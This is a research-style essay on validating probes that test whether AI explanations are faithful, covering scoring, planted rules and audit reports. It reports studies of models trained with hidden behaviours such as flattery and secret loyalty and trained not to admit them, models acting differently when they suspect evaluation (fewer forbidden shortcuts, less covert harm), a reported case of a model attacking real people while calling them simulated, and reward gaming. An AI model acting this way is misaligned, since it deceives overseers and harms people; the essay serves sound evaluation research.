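The filler tokens test scored 0.824 with Qwen on fact-checking but 0.280 with Gemma on the same task. Unless many of the Gemma pairs tied, the test usually rated the unfaithful explanation higher there. These figures come from a preprint, in which filler tokens averages 0.49, behind paraphrasing (0.55) and CC-SHAP on reasoning (0.56), but the abstract of the published paper names filler tokens as the best method overall. Versions of the paper differ on whether a rise in the answer's probability counts the same as a fall, which may explain the change. Because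 the test's scores differed so much between Qwen and Gemma, it needs checking on the model being explained.

### Why the insertion test scores zero

A diagnosticity of 0.000 probably means that the two explanations almost always tied on the insertion test, not that the wrong one always scored better. The test is pass/fail, and an explanation can fail only if an inserted word changes the answer. If no inserted word does, both explanations pass, and the formula counts the tie as a failure of the test.

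The formula is hard on every yes-or-no test. To win a pair, the test has to pass the faithful explanation and fail the unfaithful one. If it decided each by tossing a coin, it would do so in a quarter of pairs, so the usual baseline of 0.5 is the wrong comparison. A fairer version gives half credit for ties:

adjusted diagnosticity = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (all pairs)

A test that never fails anything then scores 0.5, as an uninformative test should. Testers should also report the number of ties. Simulatability's score of 0.013 could mean that nearly all the other pairs tied or that the test got most of them wrong, and those problems need different fixes. Ties are common on easy questions, such as the near-paraphrases in Hong and Roth's study.

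The other way to deal with ties is to grade the result by how far the answer's probability moved, as Siegel and colleagues did for inserted words. Zaman and Srivastava scored four tests both ways. On fact-checking with Qwen, the difference was large:

| Test | Yes-or-no score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 | 0.493 |
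| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.561 |

Graded scoring did better for all four tests on all four tasks, raising the average from 0.08 to 0.55. Much of that gain is weak evidence of improvement, because breaking ties at random would also raise a test that mostly ties to about 0.5. The adding-mistakes test rose from 0.074 to 0.493, which is still no better than guessing. The filler-tokens and early-answering tests ended far above 0.5, so for those two, graded scoring recovered information that yes-or-no scoring lost.

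The same applies to the loan model whose refusal rate fell from 97% to 60% without the officer's note. One explanation mentions only debt, which implies that the rate will stay at 97%. According to another, the note matters somewhat, which a predictor takes to mean a rate of 70%. Both explanations are right about the model's most common answer, which is still to decline. But the squared error is 0.137 for the first and 0.010 for the second.

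An effect can still be hard to see in probabilities close to 0 or 1. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five models that return probabilities instead of text, using 86 cases with planted rules. Some rules needed both of two triggers, and others needed only one. Where either trigger is enough, removing one barely changes the probability. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1.

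Delaunay used KernelSHAP, which removes groups of words to estimate what each contributes. Using probabilities, KernelSHAP correctly recovered the relation between the triggers for 57% to 82% of the either-trigger rules, depending on the model. Using log odds, it recovered 89% to 100%, with no extra runs. The two scales did about equally well on rules that needed both triggers. However, log odds need a model that reports its probabilities, because 30 sampled answers are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 99%.

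### When an edit doesn't take hold

All of this assumes that the testers know which explanation is faithful. If an edit fails, the model keeps using its old reason, and the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may be reversed.

Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. An edited model should give the faithful explanation lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This happened in nearly all pairs for fact-checking, less often for multi-step questions and object counting, and in fewer than half of the pairs for analogies. Zaman and Srivastava think the analogy edits, which involved national capitals, clashed with very widely known facts.

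A little arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. If a share q of the labels is right, and the test picks the truly faithful explanation in a share a of the pairs, then (assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated)

measured diagnosticity = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

A good test with a = 0.9 appears to score 0.74 when 80% of the labels are right, and 0.46 when 45% are. At 50%, every test scores 0.5. The analogy results therefore provide very little evidence about the tests. CC-SHAP's scores there should not count for or against it, even though they include the highest in the whole comparison, 0.939 with Gemma, and some of its lowest, 0.318 and 0.345 with Qwen.

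Perplexity isn't conclusive either, since a sentence naming the real capital may have low perplexity only because it is familiar. A more direct check is to ask the edited model a question for which the two reasons imply different answers. For the copy that should believe Khan had seven children, the question could be whether he had more than ten. This is an informative probe, run on a model where the tester already knows what the answer should be.

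Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. Within each task, the scores under the two methods correlated at 0.90 or more, but the tests ranked differently. Paraphrasing's score fell from 0.561 to 0.478 on fact-checking and rose from 0.561 to 0.683 on analogies. The correlations are probably high partly because the yes-or-no tests score close to zero under both methods.

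Two other results from the study are more worrying for anyone hoping to use a ready-made test. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the filler-token test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.475, and the early-answering test's score fell from 0.752 to 0.504. In a comparison of model sizes, which used versions of Qwen further trained to follow instructions, the filler-token test scored only 0.299 on the same task with the 7B model. So a test can look excellent with tidy explanations on one model and be useless with real explanations or on a closely related model. It is safer to validate a test on the model it will be used on, with explanations in that model's own style.

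### Models trained to follow a planted rule

Training can instil a rule more deeply than a sentence in the prompt can. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between pairs of condos, loans, holidays and other options on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

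The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and inferred from them the weights it was using. These inferred weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models reported weights that correlated with the inferred ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. For the original models, which lacked the planted preferences, the correlations on the same questions were 0.10 and −0.01.

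That last comparison is valuable for testing probes because a character is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a predictor can't guess the rule from common sense. Predictors often could in Poché and colleagues' experiments. Plunkett and colleagues were also right to compare the reports with the weights the models had learned rather than the intended ones. The correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of weights leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained, so even an explanation that gave the intended weights exactly would be partly wrong.

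In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could write up to 25,000 tokens while exploring a target model, then make ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the agent's guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

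Detection rates depended heavily on how the researchers planted the hidden behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours learned from documents when models had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. Its advantage was modest for behaviours learned from conversations, and largely disappeared with the stronger training. A detection rate from one kind of planted model may therefore be far too optimistic for another. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, and the agent faces no penalty for wrong guesses, so the benchmark provides no false-alarm rate.

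Planted behaviours need checking as much as edited facts do. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every one of their Llama models showed its behaviour more than the untrained model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard in advance for 13 AuditBench models. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its difference from ordinary Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If someone had used all 13 to validate a set of probes, some of the behaviours the probes "missed" would have been ones the models barely showed.

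Having people label real explanations avoids the need to plant anything. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had experts label over 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, more than 300 of them as unfaithful, and compared eleven methods for detecting the unfaithful ones. Experts can spot reasoning that contradicts its own conclusion, but they can't see what the model's answers depend on, so a test that agrees with their labels may only measure how plausible an explanation seems to them.

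Automatic labels also have problems. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and concluded that faithfulness figures depend on the classifier. Labels based on planted hints are unreliable too. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Planted rules with a measured effect on the model's answers are the better standard when testers have the resources to use them.

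### A validation recipe

For a set of counterfactual probes, the work could go as follows:

1. Plant rules like those on the list of rivals, with one cause, with two causes that are both needed, and with two where either is enough. The cheapest way is to write the rule into the model's instructions. It doesn't matter that the model could then recite the rule, because the testers supply the explanations.
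2. Check that each rule took hold, on inputs that won't serve as probes. Discard the failures before scoring any explanation.
3. Write a faithful explanation from the model's measured behaviour, and several unfaithful ones that a reasonable person might believe.
4. Score all of them with the chosen probes, then again with probes drawn at random from the same pool, on the same budget.
5. Choose a cut-off for rejecting an explanation using some of the planted rules, and measure the error rates on the others.

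The unfaithful explanations in step 3 deserve the most thought, since almost any probe will expose an absurd one. CHIVE's false claims about behaviour that wasn't planted are a good model, because Karvonen and colleagues took them from hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing. Some of the unfaithful explanations should also be nearly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*, people saw explanations that were correct 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the time and then described the rule they thought an AI was using. At those levels, 14, 17, 4 and 2 people respectively got the rule right. People evidently couldn't tell slightly wrong explanations from perfect ones, and a set of probes may have the same weakness.

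Comparing the chosen probes with the random probes in step 4 shows whether selection was worth the effort. In the loan example, the chosen pair scores 0.90 and random probes score 0.66. If chosen and random probes score about the same on real models, the predictions behind the ranking may be poor, or the pool may contain too few useful probes for selection to matter. Confirming a small difference takes many cases. For example, it takes about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of a significant result when distinguishing a diagnosticity of 0.6 from 0.5.

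The direction of a difference needs checking as well as its size. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models when it was already known which should be more faithful. Every measure showed a significant difference, but one ranked the models in the wrong order.

Step 5 is necessary because diagnosticity only compares two explanations, while a tester usually has one and must accept or reject it. Suppose the faithful explanation predicts 95% of one model's answers and the unfaithful one predicts 85%, while on a noisier model they predict 75% and 65%. The faithful explanation scores higher on both models, so diagnosticity is 1. But a cut-off high enough to reject the unfaithful explanation at 85% also rejects the faithful one at 75%. Scoring each explanation relative to the highest accuracy that the model's randomness allows would help.

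A test's false-alarm rate is the share of faithful explanations it wrongly rejects. The usual approach is to fix this rate, for example at 5%, and report the share of unfaithful explanations the test catches. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the detection rate at 95% and reports the false-alarm rate. Either is fine as long as both numbers appear. The false-alarm rate is uncertain when there are few cases. For example, five false alarms among 100 faithful explanations are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

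The last comparison is the cost of each correct verdict beyond those the testers would get by accepting every explanation without a test. Suppose they have 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations, each verdict costs $0.60, and both the chosen and the random probes wrongly reject five faithful explanations. If the chosen probes catch 80 of the unfaithful explanations and the random ones catch 60, they give 175 and 155 correct verdicts. Accepting every explanation would give 100 correct verdicts for free, so the probes add only 75 and 55, at $1.60 and $2.18 each. Dividing the cost by all the correct verdicts instead gives $0.69 and $0.77, which makes the benefit of choosing probes look smaller. Any extra cost of ranking the probes should be added to the figure for the chosen probes. The cost of planting the rules can be left out because both sets of probes use the same planted models.

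## What passing or failing the probes shows

The error rates measured on planted rules show how much a single verdict is worth. Take a set of probes that wrongly rejects 5% of faithful explanations and catches 80% of unfaithful ones. If half of all explanations are faithful to begin with, the chance that one which passes is faithful is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%

If only a fifth of explanations are faithful, passing the probes raises the chance that an explanation is faithful to just 54%. Likewise, if 90% are faithful, an explanation that fails still has a 36% chance of being faithful. These figures assume that real unfaithful explanations are about as hard to catch as the planted ones.

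### Reading a pass

A pass supports the explanation only against rivals that predicted a different answer. Suppose the explanation, F, is the debt rule. The tester gives it a probability of 1/2, and 1/8 to each of four rivals: low income, a bad note, high debt *and* a bad note, and high debt *or* a bad note. The tester raises the income, removes the note and keeps debt at 45% of income. With 10% noise, one refusal raises the probability of F to 75%. But the "or" rule also predicts a refusal, so it stays a quarter as probable as F, and repeated refusals of this application can't raise F above 80%. Only a probe for which the two rules predict different answers, such as lowering the debt and leaving the note in place, can raise it further.

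The range of inputs probed matters as much as the choice of rival explanations. If every probe had an income of $80,000 or less, passing them gives little reason to trust the explanation at $500,000. A careful verdict on the loan model would therefore be "within the range of incomes and debts tested, the explanation predicted the decisions better than the four rivals did", rather than "the explanation is faithful".

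A pass is also weak if the explanation was so vague that it made few predictions.

### Tracing a failure

The explanation isn't the only possible source of a failed probe. The edit may be flawed, the predictor may have misread the explanation, or the model may have given an untypical answer. It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new runs, because repeating a flawed probe wastes money:

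1. Read the changed input. Does it change the right facts, and leave the stated cause as the prediction assumes?
2. Read the model's answer. Does it really say what the tester recorded?
3. Give the explanation and the probe to a second predictor who hasn't seen the result. Do they make the same prediction?
4. Run the original and the changed input again, several times each, in new conversations.
5. Have someone else write the same change in different words, and run that version.

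If the failure survives all five checks, the explanation is the most likely culprit.

The second check is easy to skip when a language model reads the answers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for signs that AI research assistants were sabotaging safety research. Their automatic grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but when people reviewed a sample of these, every one was a false alarm.

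If the two predictors disagree, the explanation is ambiguous on that probe, and the tester should record an abstention instead of a failure.

Testers have to check passes as carefully as failures. A flawed edit can make an unfaithful explanation pass, so correcting only the failures biases the result in the explanation's favour. One solution is to mix passed and failed probes and have a person check the edits without knowing which passed.

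Suppose the combined loan probe fails. The model approves an applicant with an income of $50,000 and no note, although the explanation predicts a refusal. The tester first confirms that the debt is $22,500, or 45% of income, and that nothing else in the file hints at the officer's doubts. The model's letter is a plain approval, not an offer of a smaller loan. A second predictor agrees that "debt is above 40% of income" implies a refusal.

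The tester then runs the original and the probe 20 more times each. To test the wording, a second editor writes a new version with an income of $52,000 and a debt of $23,400. The last three rows of the table come from edits that change one fact at a time.

| Application | Declined | F predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | decline |
| Higher income, no note | 3 of 20 | decline |
| Same change, second editor | 4 of 20 | decline |
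| Higher income only | 18 of 20 | decline |
| No note only | 3 of 20 | decline |
| Lower debt only | 2 of 20 | approve |

If the model followed F in 90% of runs, the chance of three or fewer refusals in 20 would be less than one in a trillion, so noise can't explain the failure. The new wording makes no real difference either. Raising the income alone has little effect, while removing the note or lowering the debt usually gets the loan approved. Of the listed rules, only the one that requires both high debt and a bad note fits every row. The explanation includes a real cause but omits another that was just as necessary.

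### Right answers from the wrong process

An explanation can pass every probe and still misdescribe the computation, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did. Passing still supports a claim about the model's behaviour, but that doesn't help if the explanation is about the steps the model took.

Testers can sometimes learn more by looking for inputs on which two processes would make different mistakes. A model that combines a rough total with an exact last digit might get the middle digits of a long sum wrong and the last digit right. A model that carries digits would probably make more mistakes in sums that need many carries. If the model makes no mistakes, testers should conclude only that the explanation predicts the answers.

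### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because an input looks like a test. Suppose the loan model ignores the officer's note whenever an application looks invented. The explanation that mentions only debt would then pass every probe that uses such applications, even though the note still affects decisions about real applicants.

Current models' tendency to consider whether they are being evaluated is a serious concern. In a pre-release test described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. In Souly and colleagues' earlier tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The scenarios and ways of counting differ, so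 these numbers don't measure a trend precisely.

Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answer, and the size of any change is what matters for a probe. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers report little about this. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but according to cheema, it gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

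A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. Even so, a probe that gave reliable results on Fable 5.1 could be misleading on Fable 5.2.

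A model may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed the model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

The best defence is to make probes resemble real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a simulated tool, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Suspicion caused by the task does less harm to the test, because the model should be just as suspicious of real users if they set the same task. A realistic loan probe would use the bank's actual instructions and a real application in the bank's format, with one fact changed.

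Souly and colleagues did much the same for coding. They copied the tools and request format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran ordinary tasks in the copy. When models compared these sessions with real ones, even the best model identified the simulated session only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research still looked more like tests than real sessions did. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't get caught. An explanation that leaves out such a motive could pass the probes for the same reason.

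Testers should also measure the effect directly by running some probes with and without an obvious sign that the model is being tested. If the answers don't change, that is some evidence that this sign has no effect, but signs the testers failed to notice still might. If the answers do change, the testers should report the two rates separately, because an average would describe neither condition.

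### Causes that no edit isolates

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may affect its answer. A tester can write "this is a benchmark" or "this is not a test", but can't construct a counterfactual that changes only the suspicion. The line in peralice's experiment also told the model that someone was measuring its behaviour, which might discourage shortcuts even without any suspicion. Assuring a model that it isn't being tested could make it more suspicious. Asking the model whether it suspects a test isn't neutral either, because questions about testing may create the awareness they are supposed to measure, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

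In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief explained the attacks, the model should have held back when it believed the people were real. Yet it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

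This is good evidence against the stated reason, but it is harder to interpret than the result of removing a note from a loan file, because the model's reply to a direct question may not match what it assumed while carrying out the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that the situation is simulated.

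Other causes can't be edited, or can't be edited alone, for simpler reasons. Changing the prompt can't remove a model's training, so it can't test the explanation "I was trained to be cautious." A tester also can't change a pregnant patient's sex to male without removing the pregnancy.

In such cases the tester can use several imperfect edits with different side effects. To test for suspicion, one edit might raise it by adding a line about a benchmark, another might lower it by replacing suspiciously round numbers with realistic ones, and a control might add an irrelevant line of the same length as the benchmark line. If the first two shift the answer in opposite directions and the control has no effect, suspicion becomes a more plausible cause than any particular wording. If the edits give conflicting evidence, "not testable with these probes" is a better result to record than a pass or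 a failure.

### Training models to pass

If probes can measure how well explanations predict behaviour, developers can also use them to train models to explain themselves better. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* for the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering.

In one setting, the model being trained answered each question with and without a planted cue, such as the user's opinion of the right answer. A second model, the predictor, read the reasoning the first model gave with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor was correct. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that misled the predictor less likely.

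For planted cues, Hase and Potts scored the predictor by

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A predictor that never flags an answer as influenced by the cue scores zero, even if cues rarely influence answers. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor identified 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

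One question was about a woman who ate a donut that her husband was saving. The user added that they saw nothing wrong with it. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed and called the offence minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, said it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. The explanation improved, but the model was just as likely to flatter the user.

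In the other setting, a language model wrote general follow-up questions, and Hase and Potts kept the ones where the model's behaviour would surprise the predictor, which is a sensible way to choose probes. Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that gain came from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, the predictor improved as much without reading the reasoning as with it, because training had made the model's answers easier to guess. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. A tester who measured only accuracy with the explanation would have credited the whole gain to the explanations.

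Rewarding the model's own attempts is an alternative to rewriting. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on two 8-billion-parameter models. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question, then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. For example, suppose a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take the credit, the new explanation should mention the secrecy.

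The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset the models hadn't trained on. Ordinary training on labelled examples taught the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answers, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still didn't mention those influences in their explanations. A model can therefore leave out information that it has and that its explanation needs.

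Models can game a simple reward like this one. If insertions change the answer in only 10% of examples, a model that never mentions them gets 90% of the reward without ever revealing their influence. Balancing the examples removes that incentive. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the models were shortening their explanations to avoid mistakes or copying the question to be sure of mentioning the insertion, and report finding neither.

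A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency across related inputs, and they include consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of itself. Training can change either one to match the other. The loan model could start to report that it uses the officer's note, or it could stop using it. Either change would let it pass the same probes, but only the second would help an applicant with an unfair note. Pres and colleagues add that consistency training needs to be combined with ordinary training on correct answers, to rule out trivial solutions. For example, a loan model would be perfectly consistent if it declined everyone and said so.

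### Why trained probes stop being a test

Before a model is trained on a probe, a correct prediction on that probe is evidence about cases the tester didn't run. Training on the probe weakens that evidence, because the model may have learned only the particular question, the format of the cue or the habits of the predictor. For example, it may mention every professor who appears in a prompt and still hide the influence of a loan officer. *where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that training on evaluations can teach models to recognise patterns common to evaluations, so the old probes may also become easier to spot as tests.

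The usual precaution is to hold out some probes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE to make training questions about the effects of edits. It held out 200 questions from 72 prompts. It also removed all other questions based on those prompts, so that the model couldn't learn about a test prompt from a different edit of it. This left 4,520 questions for training. But the held-out questions came from the same process as the training questions, so they can't show whether the skill extends to another kind of probe.

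Transfer to probes not used in training is a harder test, and the results are mixed. Hase and Potts trained on six kinds of cue and kept another six for testing. The gains carried over to the unseen cues, and training a smaller model on one dataset raised its score by 28 to 47 points on three others. But for cues that argued against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. They saw no transfer between planted cues and general follow-up questions. In Cheah and colleagues' study, training on random words helped one model a little with users' opinions. Training on users' opinions didn't help it with random words, and the other model showed no transfer in either direction.

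Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. They trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour, and the models also improved in held-out settings. Predicting these changes is a narrower skill than writing an explanation, and Cheah and colleagues' results show that a model can have the first skill without the second.

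To test a trained model independently, testers should keep whole kinds of edit out of training and use a predictor that played no part in it. For example, if training used inserted opinions, the test could use real neighbouring cases. The developers also have to avoid using the test results to choose between versions of the model. Suppose they train 20 versions that would each pass 80% of probes in the long run, and keep whichever does best on 100 held-out probes. The winner will score about 87% on those probes, with the extra 7 points due to luck, so the developers would need a new set of probes to estimate its real pass rate.

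### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a verdict only if the auditor states what could have changed it. For the failed loan probe, the auditor might record the following entries, in which the prices are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "Debt is above 40% of income", read as a complete rule |
| Range | Debts of 35% to 55% of income, incomes of $25,000 to $52,000, with or without the note "doubtful" |
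| Rivals | Low income; bad note; high debt and bad note; high debt or bad note; 20% reserved for none of these |
| Pool | The eight changed applications, all valid |
| Selection rule | Highest expected information gain about the verdict, then single changes to locate the cause |
| Runs | 1 to find the failure and 120 fresh ones, 20 for each of six applications |
| Cost | $10.00 to write the edits and $1.21 for the runs |
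| Failures | Two of four distinct edits: removing the note, alone or with a higher income |
| Abstentions | None |
| Verdict | Unfaithful as a complete rule; debt mattered, but so did the note |

The auditor should report how they chose the probes, so that readers don't take "two of four" to mean that the explanation fails for half of ordinary applicants. The auditor should also list any probes they rejected and explain why, since discarding awkward cases is an easy way to protect an explanation. For the same reason, they should count abstentions separately.

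The report should also state the model's version, the predictor used and its accuracy without the explanation, and the probes' error rates on planted rules. It should say whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether its developers had trained it on similar probes. Readers need the raw record as well as a summary. Karvonen and colleagues keep every edited prompt and answer from each CHIVE investigation, so anyone who doubts a conclusion can reread or repeat the experiments.

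If an auditor publishes every probe, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. An auditor who expects to test the next version of the model can instead publish the method and most of the probes, and keep one kind of edit private until that test is over.
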